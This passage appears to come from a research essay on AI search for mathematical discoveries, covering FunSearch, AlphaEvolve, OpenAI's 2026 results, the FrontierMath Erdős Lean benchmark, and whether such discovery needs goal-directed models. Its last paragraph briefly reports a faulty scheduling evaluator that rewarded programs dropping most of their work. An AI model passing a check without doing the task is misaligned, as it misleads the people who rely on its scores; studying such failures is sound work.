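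Jain and colleagues ran experiments in which models controlled the whole search. On the docking task, they tested four models in the same flexible agent system, and every newer model configuration lowered the simulated cost on both random seeds. When they compared four search methods using one model, the ranking of the methods changed with the seed. This suggests that the choice of outer procedure can matter less when a model runs the search. But they used only two seeds, and the newer models had a higher reasoning setting than the oldest, which may explain some of their advantage.

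### Results without an evolutionary loop

In 2026, AI systems solved several open mathematical problems without any published program store or selection rule. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It also mentions that one of the company's unreleased models had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May. The models appear to have produced these results without a search loop, but OpenAI may have used a great deal of search that it didn't describe.

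Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, recount the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that in such announcements companies report successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing used or the extent of human guidance. Each omission could hide part of what a search loop would otherwise do. A company might draw a thousand solutions in parallel and keep the one that passes a check, which is repeated sampling. It might also try many problems and announce only those it solved. If it solved ten out of 1,000, announcing only those ten would account for 6.6 bits.

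Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave a price for its successful solutions but didn't say how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve. The blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a claim that two other models have since proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window. If so, that result didn't require an elaborate loop. But by then the problem was already known to be within reach of an AI, and finding that out may have been a large part of the original search.

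Adamczewski, of the research organization Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, designed a test that avoids most of these difficulties. A model has to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, writing in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It can run code, delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes and consult 476,000 mathematics papers, but it has no internet access or human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

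Two successes in single attempts are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they matter because this setting suits an evolutionary loop so badly. Lean reports errors but doesn't score how close an attempt is to a proof, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues had considered theorem proving out of FunSearch's reach for that reason. A system that succeeds here has to judge for itself whether a lemma is worth keeping, so the agent does at least some of the evaluator's usual work.

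The agent's added tools may contribute little to its results. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, neither the delegation and memory tools nor the library of papers improved accuracy over a basic agent, though most of the conjectures might have been too hard or too easy for the tools to matter. Ono Filho similarly found that additions to the loop had little effect on a strong model.

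Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. That count includes solutions from Epoch's official runs, its less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and work by others with or without AI. Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs in October. Epoch links to transcripts for its own attempts where it has published them, and to Lean proofs and papers for OpenAI's. A checked proof shows that a result is correct, but not how many attempts came before it or what guided them. The October release therefore shows how much such systems can now achieve, but little about whether the search happened inside the model or around it.

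### What hard discovery requires

Hard discoveries don't require a goal-directed model when the problem has a test that is quick to run and gives graded scores. FunSearch found the 512-element cap set using Codey, a model that wrote one short function at a time, kept nothing between calls and never saw the scoring code. At most, Codey could have had a goal that lasted for a few lines. AlphaEvolve's models had more information about their task, but each call still produced only an edit, and the evaluator's score determined whether that edit was kept.

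A narrower version of the claim is plausible where no graded test exists. Some part of the system has to recognize partial progress, and in the Lean experiments only the agent can do this. This requires the agent to pursue the assigned problem for up to 72 hours, which is a kind of goal-directed behavior. It doesn't require the model to have a goal before the task or keep one afterwards, and none of these results is evidence that it does.

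A search can be harmful even if its model has no goals. With the faulty scheduling evaluator, the search produced programs that dropped most of their work, and the evaluator would have selected such programs even if random edits had produced them. Making the model less goal-directed would not have fixed the score.
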